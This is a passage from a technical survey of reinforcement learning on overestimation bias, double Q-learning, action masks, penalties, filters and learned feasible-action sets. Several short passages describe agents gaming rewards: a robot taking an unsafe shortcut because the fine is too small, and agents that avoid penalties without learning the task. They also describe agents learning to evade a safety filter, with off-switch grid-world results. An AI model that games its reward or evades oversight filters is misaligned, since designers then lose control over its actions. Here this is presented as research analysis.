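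The bias is largest when all actions are equally good. If the best action's value exceeds the second best's by more than 2e, no error can change their order and the bias disappears. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expect close to the largest possible bias in navigation, where many movements lead to places of similar value, and a smaller bias in games with few good moves.

They also note that a function approximator's errors are generally not independent. Van Hasselt and colleagues later proved a version that doesn't need independence. If a state has m equally good actions, and the errors in their estimated values add up to zero but are not all zero, then at least one error is positive and the maximum is too high. The excess is at least √(C/(m − 1)), where C is the mean squared error over the actions. This lower bound falls as m grows because it describes the pattern of errors that gives the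 smallest excess, but with independent random errors the bias rises with m.

A small bias can make learning fail when rewards are far away. Thrun and Schwartz consider tasks where the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal. The correct Q-values rise by a factor of 1/γ with each step towards the goal, so neighbouring values far from the goal are almost equal, and a slight overestimate can reverse their order. For a path of 60 steps, they expect learning to fail if e exceeds 0.019 with two actions, 0.0094 with five or 0.007 with twenty, whatever the discount factor. These limits assume that all values after the first step are correct and that the first update receives the full bias.

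In their simulated robot task with five actions, the most successful of six approximators failed completely at a discount factor of 0.98. With another, learned values often exceeded their correct targets by 10 or more, although no return could be above 1.

### Action sets of different sizes

Two states in a constructed example both have a true value of 10. One has 2 allowed actions and the other has 20, all equally good, and e is 0.5. The average bias is 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.167 in the first state and 0.5 × 19/21 = 0.452 in the second. The learner values the states at 10.167 and 10.452 on average, so the agent prefers the one with more actions even though it is no better. In a single comparison, the state with 20 actions looks better with probability 20/22, or 91%, because the largest of the 22 errors is equally likely to belong to any action.

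If both states had 20 actions, both would have a bias of 0.452 and neither would gain an advantage. The harm comes from the 0.286 difference in bias, which can outweigh a real advantage of the state with fewer actions. However, a preference for larger action sets does not prove bias, because extra options have real value when they differ and the agent can tell which is best.

Masking reduces the bias by reducing m. If a network has 100 outputs and the mask leaves 5, the bias falls from (99/101)e = 0.98e to (4/6)e = 0.67e. The mask removes 95% of the actions but only about a third of the bias, because the five remaining estimates still contain errors and the maximum selects the highest. The calculation assumes that the excluded outputs have the same average and spread of errors as the allowed ones. Untrained outputs can have much larger errors, as in the stop/go example, and then the mask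 removes more of the bias.

A mask can also make the bias less even across states. Suppose two states each have 100 outputs, but only 5 actions are allowed in one and all 100 in the other. Without a mask, both states have a bias of 0.98e. With the mask, the biases are 0.67e and 0.98e, so the agent favours the less restricted state. The mask is still necessary, but the learner also needs a correction for the maximum.

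More data reduces the bias, but slowly. *ADDQ* (Döring, Wille and colleagues, 2025) studies a choice between "left" and "right", which lead to states with different numbers of actions and different levels of reward noise. The side with the lower average reward can look better if it has more actions or noisier rewards. The paper proves that the bias is at least proportional to σ√(log k)/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, k is the number of actions and N is the number of samples per action. For the same σ, a state with 20 actions needs about 4.3 times as many samples per action as a state with 2 to have the same bound.

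### Double Q-learning

The maximum uses one set of estimates both to select an action and to value it, so the error that helped an action win also enters the target. In *Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt separates the two jobs. The learner keeps two tables, Q₁ and Q₂, and treats each transition as follows:

1. Choose one of the tables at random for updating, say Q₁.
2. Find the action a* in A(s′) with the highest Q₁(s′, a*).
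3. Move Q₁(s, a) towards r + γ · Q₂(s′, a*).

If Q₂ is drawn, the tables exchange roles. Because the tables learn from different transitions, the error of Q₂ at a* is unrelated to the selection of a* using Q₁. When the actions are equally good and the errors are unbiased and independent, the target is correct on average for any number of actions. In the two-state example, both biases fall to zero.

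Double Q-learning underestimates when the actions differ in value, because Q₁ sometimes selects an inferior action and Q₂ then gives that action its lower value. In a constructed example, one action is worth 1 and another 0, with errors uniform between −1 and 1. Q₁ selects the wrong action one time in eight, so the double estimate averages 0.875. An ordinary maximum averages 1.042, which is closer to the true value of 1. Van Hasselt acknowledges that the double estimator sometimes underestimates and shows that the algorithm still converges to the optimal policy.

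The second table also helps to measure the bias. Comparing predicted and obtained returns shows the total excess but not how much of it comes from the maximum. The average of Q₁(s′, a*) − Q₂(s′, a*) measures that part, provided that both tables have the same average error for each action and their remaining errors are independent. The average can be calculated separately for states with few and with many allowed actions. In the two-state example, the results would be 0.167 and 0.452.

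### Double DQN

Van Hasselt and colleagues adapted the method to deep networks without training a second one. A DQN already has a main network and a target network, so their Double DQN selects the next action with the main network and values it with the target network:

y = r + γ · Q_target(s′, a*), where a* is the action in A(s′) with the highest Q_main(s′, a*).

In the original Atari work, every action in the game's list was a candidate for a*.

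DQN overestimated values in all 49 test games, by varying amounts. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores fell just as its value estimates began to climb, while Double DQN learned much more steadily. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, the median score over the 49 games rose from 93.5% with DQN to 114.7% with Double DQN. The two agents differed only in the update target, so the comparison isolates the effect of the correction well. In Centipede, however, the score fell from 63% to 21%. DQN played Pong optimally despite slightly overestimating its returns.

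Double DQN only partly corrects the overestimation because its target network is an old copy of the main network and has many of the same errors. Immediately after each copy, the two networks are identical and Double DQN reverts to ordinary Q-learning. Van Hasselt and colleagues therefore tripled the interval between copies in a tuned version.

### The minimum of two critics

Clipped double Q-learning is a more cautious correction. It trains two networks, selects an action with one of them, and uses the lower of their two values for that action in the target. Xue, Kudenko and Khosla (*Towards unbiased action value estimation in reinforcement learning*, 2026) note that TD3 and SAC use it. These are popular actor-critic algorithms for continuous control, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and others (the critics) estimate their values. Xue and colleagues warn that taking the minimum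 suppresses overestimation but tends to cause underestimation.

In the example with actions worth 1 and 0, the clipped target averages 0.625, compared with 0.875 for Double Q-learning. Taking the minimum adds a second source of underestimation, because the lower of two noisy estimates is too low on average even when the selected action is the best one.

The order of the minimum and the maximum also matters. A program can select an action first and then take the lower value, or take the lower value for every action and then the maximum. The following constructed table gives the average bias of the next-state value in units of e, for equally good actions and two estimators with independent uniform errors:

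| Allowed actions | One estimator | Double Q-learning | Select, then take the lower value | Lower value of each action, then maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0 | −0.17 | −0.07 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0 | −0.004 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0 | −0.0002 | 0.82 |

Taking the maximum last brings back most of the bias when there are many actions, because the maximum favours actions that both estimators happen to overrate. The air traffic system of Li and colleagues computes its target in this order. If all 27 of its combined manoeuvres were allowed and equally good, the bias would be 0.66e, compared with 0.93e for a single network. The bias therefore still depends on the size of the action set, even though the target uses both networks.

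### Training two deep Q-functions

Double DQN takes only one idea from double Q-learning, the separation of selecting an action from valuing it. Nagarajan and colleagues tested whether deep networks can also use the rest of the algorithm, in which two Q-functions learn from each other and from different data. Their agent has one network with shared hidden layers and two sets of outputs. Each set selects the next action for its own target, and the other set values that action. Both selection and valuation use target networks. At each update, each set learns from its own batch of transitions, drawn from a common memory.

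In tests on 57 Atari games, with five training runs per game, Double DQN overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge. The new agent still overestimated, but by less than Double DQN in 42 games. It learned better than Double DQN in 47 games, and its interquartile mean score (the average of the middle half of the human-normalised results) was 31% higher.

Two variants differed in how many layers the Q-functions shared. The interquartile mean was 32% above that of Double DQN when they shared only the early image-processing layers, and 23% above when the networks were fully separate. Both variants often underestimated values, and the separate networks had the lowest estimates. In another test on 11 games, giving each Q-function its own memory reduced overestimation again but made the agent with separate networks much worse.

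The new agent updates its network half as often as Double DQN, which might itself slow the growth of errors. Nagarajan and colleagues checked this by doubling the new agent's update rate on the 11 games. It still overestimated less than Double DQN, although its scores fell. Halving Double DQN's update rate did not improve its scores. The lower bias therefore comes at least partly from the second Q-function. The evidence linking bias to performance is weaker, because neither the least biased nor the most independent variant scored highest. Every game used the full list of 18 actions, so these results do not show how the method behaves when the allowed set changes.

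### Adjusting the correction to each action

Since Q-learning tends to overestimate and Double Q-learning to underestimate, Döring and colleagues mix them in proportions that vary with the state and action. Their method, ADDQ, is distributional, which means that it learns a probability distribution of returns for each action instead of only the average. It keeps two such estimators, A and B. If A is due for an update and prefers action a* in the next state, the average of its target is

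r + γ [β · Q_A(s′, a*) + (1 − β) · Q_B(s′, a*)].

With β = 1 this is Q-learning, and with β = 0 it is Double Q-learning. To set β, the program divides the variance of the returns for the action it is updating by the average variance over all actions in the same state. A ratio above 1.25 gives β = 0.25, a ratio below 0.75 gives β = 0.75, and any ratio in between gives β = 0.5. If A values a* at 10 and B values it at 8, the next-state value is 8.5 for a high-variance action and 9.5 for a low-variance one. When the action set changes, the average variance should cover only A(s), because otherwise the untrained distributions of excluded actions will affect β.

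In a small grid world with a false goal and a region of very noisy, low rewards, Q-learning overestimated the noisy region, while Double Q-learning underestimated values where the actions differed widely in value. ADDQ had a much smaller bias than either parent method. Döring and colleagues also added the rule to two distributional versions of DQN and tested them on 10 Atari games, with 10 runs each. ADDQ scored higher than the single and double estimators on several summary measures and did not fail completely in any game. It also improved on both in five simulated robot-control tasks, but clipped double Q-learning did far better. The best correction therefore depends on the task. The thresholds for β are reasonable, but Döring and colleagues did not derive them.

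### Errors that both estimators share

All these corrections rely on disagreement between estimators, so they cannot detect an error the estimators share. If each estimate is the true value plus a shared error b and an independent error, evaluating the selected action with Q₂ instead of Q₁ removes the effect of selecting a high independent error, but b stays in the target because it is in both estimates.

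In a constructed example, five allowed actions are each worth 1. Both networks estimate four of them exactly. Neither was trained on the fifth, and each overestimates it by 1 plus an independent error between −0.5 and 0.5. The fifth action therefore always has the highest estimate, at least 1.5. The average next-state value is 2 with either a single network or Double Q-learning, and taking the lower of the two networks' values reduces it only to 1.83. Even the minimum over a thousand such networks would be at least 1.5. The measurement Q₁(s′, a*) − Q₂(s′, a*) averages zero because the shared error cancels, so a builder who relied on it would find no bias.

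A second estimator helps with missing data only if it has data where the first has none. Van Hasselt and colleagues had fitted a curve for each action with a few states missing. To test the double estimator, they fitted a second curve for each action with different states missing. The second curve was usually accurate where the first was wrong, so the average bias fell close to zero. But two networks that learn from the same agent's experience usually lack data on the same actions in the same states.

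The design of the networks can make their errors even more alike. Nagarajan and colleagues start the two sets of outputs with identical weights. If the agent never takes an action, training leaves the output weights for that action unchanged in both sets. Because the two sets also share their hidden layers, their values for the action remain almost the same throughout training. Separate networks with different starting weights would disagree more, and taking the minimum would then remove part of the error. But the disagreement would come from the random starting weights and the way each network generalises, not from evidence about the action.

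Xue and colleagues drop the maximum from the update target, as SARSA does, so the target doesn't use the outputs for untried actions. They train a state-value function V(s), the expected return from a state under the agent's current behaviour, and use r + γV(s′) as the target for both V and Q. Across ten Atari games, their deep version matched or exceeded the baselines, including Double DQN and its clipped form. However, V reflects what the agent did, including its random exploratory moves. The greedy choice also still compares all the Q-values, so it can select an overestimated action.

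Masking an excluded action removes the error that both estimators share for it, but an allowed action that neither has tried needs a different remedy because it may be the best choice. Thrun and Schwartz suggested in 1993 adding artificial training examples with low target values where data are sparse. These examples lower the estimate whether or not the two networks agree on it.

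## Choosing between masks, penalties and action replacement

Three common ways to keep an agent inside a known allowed set A(s) are to mask excluded actions, subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent takes one, or replace each excluded action with an allowed one. The choice changes what the Q-values mean. With a mask, they are the returns of an agent that never leaves A(s). With a penalty, they include the penalties the agent expects to incur. With action replacement, they depend on whether the program credits a result to the action the agent proposed or the one that was executed.

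### Fines that are too small

In a constructed example, a delivery robot receives a penalty of 0.3 per step, and an unsafe shortcut saves it five steps. The designer adds a penalty of 1 for taking the shortcut. Without discounting, the shortcut avoids 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 in step penalties, so its return is still 0.5 higher than the safe route's. Q-learning correctly learns this difference, and the robot obtains exactly the predicted return. Nothing is overestimated, but if the true objective rules out the shortcut, the robot is hacking its reward.

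A penalty of 2 would deter the robot here, but not where a shortcut saves ten steps, which is worth 3. To deter every violation, the penalty must exceed the largest advantage that any excluded action has over the best allowed action in the same state. The designer rarely knows this number, because it is a difference between the Q-values that training is supposed to find. A cruder bound is the largest possible return. If ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, this bound is 100, so any penalty above 100 is enough, but it would be more than a hundred times the largest ordinary reward.

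If a violation also ends the episode, its penalty must exceed the total step penalty the robot would incur by finishing the task, which is 3.6 with 12 steps left.

Infeasible actions are easier to deter. If driving at a wall leaves the robot where it was, the attempt already loses 0.3, and even a small penalty adds to that loss. The failed attempts also give the network data on the infeasible action, whereas a mask provides none. In a simulator these attempts only take time, but on a real machine they may cause damage.

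Several fines at once are harder to balance, as Kalweit and colleagues found on the simulated motorway.

### Fines that are too large

A penalty of 100 removes the incentive to break the rule but makes the network harder to train. Q-networks commonly minimise the squared error, whose gradient grows in proportion to the error. Suppose ordinary predictions miss their targets by about 0.5, while the network still outputs 5 for an excluded action whose target is −95. The error is 100, so the gradient with respect to the network's output is about 200 times as large for this record as for an ordinary one. Because the outputs share weights, the same step also shifts the values of allowed actions, and bootstrapping carries those errors into other states.

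The usual safeguards against large penalties also cause problems. Capping the gradient for each batch keeps the step small, but the penalized record then determines most of its direction, so the network learns little from the ordinary records. Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 reduces a penalty of 100 to 1, which may again be too small. Without clipping, the network must also represent values from −95 to 5, although the choice between two allowed actions may depend on a difference of 0.1.

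A very large penalty can make even an accurate learner too cautious. If an allowed action has a 1% chance of causing an accidental violation, a penalty of 100 lowers its expected return by 1, as much as the largest ordinary reward. The designer chose the penalty's size only to deter violations, not to measure the harm they do, so it doesn't justify this much caution.

### Masks in policy-gradient methods

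Policy-gradient methods train the policy directly. The network outputs a score for each action, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Training raises the probability of actions that did better than the policy's average and lowers the probability of those that did worse. To mask an action, the program replaces its logit with a very large negative number, which makes its probability practically zero.

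In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) gave what they believed to be the first theoretical justification for invalid action masking, which successful game-playing programs already used. In any state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked policy is a differentiable function of the network's weights, and the standard policy gradient theorem applies to it. Training therefore improves the policy the agent actually follows.

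Their example has four actions with equal logits, so each has probability 0.25. If the agent takes the first action and gets a return of 1, the gradient for the four logits is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25). If the third action is masked, the other three each have probability 1/3 and the gradient is (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33). The masked action's logit receives no update in this state, just as a masked Q-learner never trains its outputs for excluded actions.

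Huang and Ontañón then compared masks with penalties in µRTS, a small real-time strategy game in which the agent had to send a worker to harvest resources. They trained the agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm. Each action specifies the square of the unit that should carry it out, and usually only two squares hold a unit the agent can command, out of 16 on the smallest map and 576 on the largest. Harvesting a resource and delivering it to the base each earned a reward of 1, and the researchers counted a return of 40 as solving the task. The table gives average returns over four training runs, with penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 per invalid action.

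| Map | Mask | Best of the four fines | Fine of 1 | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 0.5 | 0 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 1 | 0.25 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 0.5 | 0 | 17.4 |

The masked agents found their first reward within 0.08% of the training time on every map. The penalized agents took between 0.4% and 3.4% of the training time, and they solved only the smallest map. A penalty of 0.01 worked best on that map, while a penalty of 1, as large as the reward for harvesting a resource, discouraged the agents from exploring.

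On the largest map, agents with a penalty of zero chose an invalid unit about 198 times per episode of at most 200 steps. With a positive penalty, this number fell close to zero in nearly every setting, but the agents still harvested almost nothing on the three larger maps. They had learned to avoid the penalty without learning the task, so a low violation count alone is not a sign of success.

Another variant sampled actions from the masked probabilities but computed the gradient from the unmasked ones. It still scored well, but its policy changed much more sharply between updates, and on the largest map it took 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% when the gradient was also masked. The mask should therefore be applied when computing the gradient as well as when choosing actions, much as it should be applied to the update target in Q-learning.

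Agents whose mask was removed after training still harvested some resources, but on the largest map they chose an invalid unit about 150 times per episode. This evidence comes from one simple task, and the mask covered only the choice of unit and attack target, so actions could still be invalid in other ways.

### Allowed actions that training suppresses

The proof shows that masking is legitimate, but it doesn't explain why training without a mask goes so badly. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. In a corridor with a staircase at the far end, for example, "descend" does nothing useful before the staircase, so training lowers its probability there. The network uses the same weights at the staircase, so the probability falls there too, before the agent has ever arrived. When the agent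 does arrive, it hardly ever tries the one action it needs.

With this error, the policy underrates an allowed action by giving it too little probability, so a test that checks only for inflated values will miss it. The error can also last longer than an overestimate, because the agent rarely tries the suppressed action and so collects little evidence in its favour.

**The bound.** Let φ(s) be the features that the network's last hidden layer computes for state s. The logit of action a is the inner product of φ(s) with a weight vector for that action. Let s* be a state where a is allowed but which the agent has not yet visited. The theorem treats the features as fixed and has two conditions:

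- *Dominance.* In every visited state, a is invalid and worse than the best allowed action by a positive margin: Q(s, a) ≤ max_{b ∈ A(s)} Q(s, b) − δ(s), with δ(s) > 0.
- *Alignment.* The features of s* overlap with those of the visited states: φ(s*) · E[c(s) φ(s)] > 0. The weight c(s) is π(a | s) times the amount by which a falls short of the policy's average return in s.

Under dominance, each update moves the weight vector of a against the average E[c(s) φ(s)]. With learning rate η, this lowers the logit of a at s* by

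κ = η φ(s*) · E[c(s) φ(s)],

which is positive because of alignment. Let K be the sum of these reductions over all updates before the first visit to s*. The changes in the n logits always add up to zero, so the others rise in total by as much as this one falls. If all logits start equal, the convexity of the exponential function then implies that the denominator of the softmax cannot fall below its starting value. The numerator for a shrinks by a factor of exp(−K), which gives

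π(a | s*) ≤ exp(−K) / n.

For example, with n = 20 actions and K = 3, the probability starts at 1/20 = 5% and falls to at most 0.0498/20 = 0.25%. On average, the agent would then need about 400 visits to s* to try the action once, instead of 20.

A fine strengthens the suppression because it increases the shortfall in c(s), and therefore κ. The bound is exponential in K, but K need not grow steadily with the number of updates. Each κ also contains the action's current probability in the visited states, so later updates add less to K as that probability falls. If s* and all visited states had the same features, K would grow only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of updates.

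Zabounidis and colleagues tested whether training without a mask suppresses valid actions in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions in which invalid actions have no effect and incur no penalty. Without a mask, the probability of "descend" in states where it is allowed fell from 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million frames and stayed below 1% for over 100 million frames. In a maze from the MiniHack collection, the probability of opening a door fell from 9% to below 0.1%. With a mask, both probabilities stayed between about 50% and 100%.

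The unmasked agents recovered once they had reached staircases often enough. With the strongest of three network designs, their final return in Craftax was 43.9, compared with 45.6 for masked agents. In a simpler version of the game, the same design did no worse without a mask. The suppression therefore mainly slows training, at least in games where the agent eventually reaches the right states.

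Entropy bonuses, which reward a policy for spreading probability over many actions, are a common way to keep it exploring. In the conference version of the paper, Zabounidis and colleagues call this remedy "reactive rather than preventive". The bonus doesn't directly update the policy in states the agent hasn't visited, and it works against the suppression only after the agent reaches them and the probability has become small.

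**Replacing the exact mask.** Alignment was tested by measuring the correlation between the network's features in states where an action was allowed and in states where it wasn't. The correlation stayed between about 0.8 and 1.0 in masked training, compared with about 0.3 for "descend" without a mask. Alignment is a condition on an inner product, so a correlation is indirect evidence, but values this high make the condition plausible. Masked training doesn't require the network to distinguish the two kinds of state, because the mask does that.

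This becomes a problem if the exact mask is available only during training, as when a simulator can compute it but a physical robot cannot. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore added one output per action to predict whether the action is allowed. They trained these outputs on the exact masks and gave more weight to mistakes that would change the policy more. At deployment, the agent masks every action whose predicted probability of being allowed is 0.5 or less. The extra training lowered the feature correlation to about 0.4.

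With its own predicted masks, this agent scored 43.2 in Craftax, compared with 43.9 for the agent trained without masks. Zabounidis and colleagues describe the difference as a 2% loss. But the same agent scored 48.8 with exact masks, so relying on predictions lowered its score by 11%. An agent trained with masks but no classifier fell from 45.6 to −0.9 when it lost the masks. Because Craftax deducts 0.1 for each lost health point, a score of −0.9 means the agent achieved almost nothing.

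The classifier was about 99% accurate. If that figure counts individual actions, a classifier judging 43 actions still makes an error roughly every two or three steps, and an error on a rare action such as "descend" can block all further progress. The conference version reports that the classifier improves on exact masking alone. In Craftax this held for the strongest network design (48.8 against 45.6) but not for the other two (28.7 against 30.4, and 38.1 against 38.3). The method needs exact masks for training, so it doesn't help a builder who has to discover the allowed set by trial.

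### Filters and the action that gets the credit

A filter sits between the agent and the environment, so the learning program can stay as it is. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) models this as a modified-action Markov decision process, which adds one function to the standard model. The function, P(a | π, s), is the probability that the environment executes action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. In the simplest case, it removes the excluded actions and rescales the probabilities of the rest. It can also depend on the whole policy, so the model covers a supervisor who inspects the policy before letting the agent act.

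When a filter replaces some of a Q-learner's actions, the learned values depend on whether the program stores the chosen action or its replacement. In a constructed example, waiting at a red light has a return of 4 and crossing would have a return of 10, but the filter replaces every attempt to cross with waiting.

- If the program stores the executed action, every record says "wait". Q(wait) converges to 4, and Q(cross) keeps its starting value. If that value is 6, the agent proposes crossing forever, and an unmasked update target in the previous state uses 6 instead of 4.
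- If the program stores the proposed action, Q(cross) also converges to 4. This is the correct prediction while the filter is in place, but the agent has no reason to prefer waiting and may cross if someone removes the filter.
- If the program stores the proposed action and also fines each replacement by 1, Q(cross) converges to 3, and the agent learns to wait.

Langlois and Everitt prove that tabular Q-learning with executed actions converges to the values the problem would have without the filter. The proof requires the agent to keep executing every action in every state, and a filter that always works prevents this. If the filter sometimes fails and lets the agent cross, the theorem applies and Q(cross) converges to 10. The agent then keeps proposing to cross and usually obtains 4, so it overestimates its return. A builder who stores executed actions should therefore still mask the update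 target, so that neither the 6 nor the 10 reaches any other state.

Storing the proposed action makes the filter part of the environment, so the agent learns to account for it. This works only if the replacement depends on the state and the agent's choice there, not on the rest of its policy. It can also lead the agent to evade the filter, for example by moving to places where the filter intervenes less. In small grid worlds, Langlois and Everitt found that Q-learning with executed actions left its off switch alone, as a supervisor would want, but drank whisky that made its later moves erratic. A designer can get the right behaviour in both cases by storing the executed action when a supervisor intervenes and the proposed action when the change is an accident the agent should avoid.

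Some filters project the proposed action onto the nearest allowed one. Suppose a vehicle may drive at up to 50 km/h and the agent proposes 60 or 90. The filter changes both to 50, so they bring the same return. A critic trained on the proposed speeds is then flat above 50, and an actor that follows the critic's gradient gets no signal to propose a lower speed. A penalty that grows with the proposal's distance from the allowed set restores the gradient, but the designer again has to choose the size of the penalty.

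### Masks for continuous actions

Rotor thrusts and steering angles are continuous, so a mask for them can't be a list of zeros and ones. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) instead describes the allowed set as a region within the full range of actions. The region must be convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and the program must be able to compute its centre and boundary.

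Their ray mask moves every proposed action a towards the centre c of the allowed region:

a′ = c + (d_allowed / d_full) · (a − c)

Here d_allowed and d_full are the distances from c, in the direction of a, to the edge of the allowed region and to the edge of the full range. In a constructed example, steering commands run from −1 to 1 and only those from 0 to 0.5 are allowed, so c is 0.25. The command −0.5 lies 0.75 to the left of c. In that direction the full range extends 1.25 from c and the allowed region 0.25, so the command becomes 0.25 − 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.10. A projection would map every command below 0, including this one, to 0. The ray mask avoids this flat region because it gives each command a different result, and the policy gradient keeps its usual form. The ray mask also shifts commands that were already allowed, such as 0.5, which becomes 0.33.

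The generator mask applies to regions in which every point is a centre plus a weighted sum of a fixed number of vectors, with weights between −1 and 1. The network outputs the weights, and one matrix multiplication turns them into an allowed action. The distributional mask is the closest to a discrete mask, because it sets the policy's probability density to zero outside the region and rescales it inside. Sampling from this density requires a slow random walk, and Stolz and colleagues had to leave one term out of the gradient. *Improving Stochastic Action Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (2026) notes that the log-probability and entropy of such distributions become intractable under complex constraints.

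Stolz and colleagues compared the masks to plain PPO and to a filter that replaced each excluded action with a random allowed one. The table gives average returns over ten training runs; higher is better.

| Method | Avoiding an obstacle | Drone in 2D | Drone in 3D | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1.2 |
| Random replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
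| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | not tested |

Replacement did as well as the masks with the drones but much worse in the other two tasks. The size of the allowed region doesn't explain the difference, since it was about 70% of the action range in the obstacle task, 28% and 25% with the drones, and 8% with the walking robot. Plain PPO did badly with the walking robot because exceeding a power limit ended the episode. Without the limit, PPO scored slightly higher than the ray mask but almost always used excluded actions.

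For the walking robot, computation took 1.6 times as long with the generator mask as with plain PPO, 2.7 times as long with the ray mask and 2.5 times as long with replacement. The distributional mask would have taken about 170 times as long. The masks also require the set of allowed actions to be convex. If a car can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, it has two separate allowed regions, and none of these masks covers both. The experiments used PPO, whose value function estimates the return from each state under the masked policy and has no outputs for excluded actions. Stolz and colleagues leave methods with a Q-function, such as TD3 and SAC, to future work.

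### Masks written into a prompt

*VAM* puts the mask in a language model's prompt and enforces it with a penalty in the reward. Each prompt gives the chess position, the legal moves and a list of allowed moves, and the model must answer with one move in a fixed format. Since the model answers in text, it can still write a move outside the list, and a checking program applies the fixed penalty when it does.

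The list is also used to widen exploration. For each position, the model produces a group of answers. If none is the move that the Stockfish chess engine rates highest, the program deletes the moves already tried from the list, even though they are legal, and prompts the model again so that it has to consider others. This repeats up to a set number of rounds.

*VAM* doesn't learn a value function. Its training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's own and dividing by the group's standard deviation. GRPO doesn't bootstrap, so overrated actions can't inflate an update target, but the size of the penalty still matters. In a made-up group of four answers with rewards of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the best move scores 2.3 more than the others. If the last answer is instead an illegal move with a penalty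 of 1, the standard deviation rises and the best move's lead over the other legal moves shrinks to 0.15. With a penalty of 10, it shrinks to 0.02. The model then learns to avoid illegal moves but learns very little about which legal move is best.

The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. On 10,000 new chess puzzles, both found more solutions than the same models trained with GRPO but without the shrinking lists, and the smaller model with the lists outperformed the larger one without them. In full games against Stockfish, their moves also weakened their positions less on average. The comparison models had the same prompt format and penalties, so these gains come from the shrinking lists and are not evidence that a mask in the prompt works better than a penalty alone.

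### When each method fits

| Situation | Method | What the value function learns | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program can list A(s) in training and in use | Mask in the choice and in the update target or gradient | Returns under allowed actions; outputs for excluded actions mean nothing | Someone removes the mask, or another program reads the excluded outputs |
| The exact mask is available only in training | Mask plus a classifier that predicts it | Returns under the exact mask | Classifier errors on rare but necessary actions |
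| A violation has a price that is sometimes worth paying | Fine equal to the harm | Returns minus expected fines | Too small a fine pays the agent to break the rule; too large a fine disrupts training |
| A safety system must be able to overrule the agent | Filter, with executed actions stored and the update target masked | Returns under allowed actions | The agent keeps proposing excluded actions and depends on the filter |
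| Actions are continuous and the allowed region is convex | Ray or generator mask | Returns of the masked policy | The region is hard to compute or has separate parts |
| A language model chooses from a list that changes | List in the prompt, a checking program and a moderate fine | Nothing, if training uses GRPO | The model ignores the list, or the fine drowns out differences between allowed actions |

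## Learning which actions are feasible or safe

Masks, penalties and filters all need a program that distinguishes allowed actions from excluded ones. Sometimes nobody can write that program, or running it takes too much computation. Reboul and colleagues give the example of civil engineering, where each action refines a building's design and checking the result against the project's constraints may take extensive simulation. Without exact masks to train a feasibility classifier on, the agent has to learn A(s) from its own attempts, and the learned set will contain mistakes.

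### Admitting too much or too little

A learned set Â(s) can admit an excluded action or remove an allowed one. Suppose it makes only the first mistake, so that A(s) is contained in Â(s) in every state. Then for any table of Q-values,

max_{a ∈ A(s)} Q(s, a) ≤ max_{a ∈ Â(s)} Q(s, a)

because every candidate on the left is also a candidate on the right. Let T be the Bellman update with A and T̂ the update with Â. The inequality gives TQ ≤ T̂Q in every entry. Both updates are also monotone, meaning that higher Q-values going in never produce lower ones coming out. Starting from Q⋆ = TQ⋆, we get

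Q⋆ ≤ T̂Q⋆ ≤ T̂(T̂Q⋆) ≤ …

and this sequence converges to the values that the learner computes with Â. Admitting excluded actions can therefore only raise the computed optimal value. If Â(s) is instead contained in A(s), all the inequalities turn round, so removing allowed actions can only lower it.

If the learned set leaves out an allowed action, the agent still predicts its own return correctly, because it acts within the smaller set, but it gets a lower return. The loss is at most δ/(1 − γ) if the best remaining action in every state has a Q⋆ within δ of the best allowed action's. If the set includes an infeasible action, the computed value can exceed any return the agent can obtain. If it includes an unsafe action, the prediction may still be accurate, but the agent breaks the safety limit.

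A learned mask can have high accuracy and still admit an excluded action in most states. Suppose each state has 100 excluded actions and the mask wrongly admits each with probability 1%, independently. It then admits at least one in 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% of states, and a single one with a high enough output raises the maximum. If the mask also wrongly removes each allowed action with probability 1%, it removes the best one in only 1% of states. The two kinds of error can also cancel in the computed value. If the allowed actions are worth 5 and 8, and the mask removes the 8 but admits an excluded action whose output is 8, the maximum is still 8, the correct value.

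An agent can discover that an allowed action is infeasible by trying it and seeing it fail, but it never tries actions that the mask removes, so it can't discover that the mask removed a feasible one. Methods for learning feasibility therefore tend to start by allowing every action. When the aim is to learn which actions are unsafe, the agent discovers a wrongly allowed action by causing an accident, so a designer may prefer to start with a small set of allowed actions.

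### Eliminating actions after failed attempts

Text adventure games are an extreme case of this problem. In Zork, a game from the late 1970s, a player can type over a thousand commands in any state, and most are useless there. The game responds to a bad command with a message such as "you cannot take that". Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues (2018), in *Learn What Not to Learn*, turned these messages into an elimination signal, which is 1 if the agent can drop the action in that state and 0 otherwise. The agent receives the signal only after trying the action. The method assumes that no optimal policy needs an action whose signal is 1.

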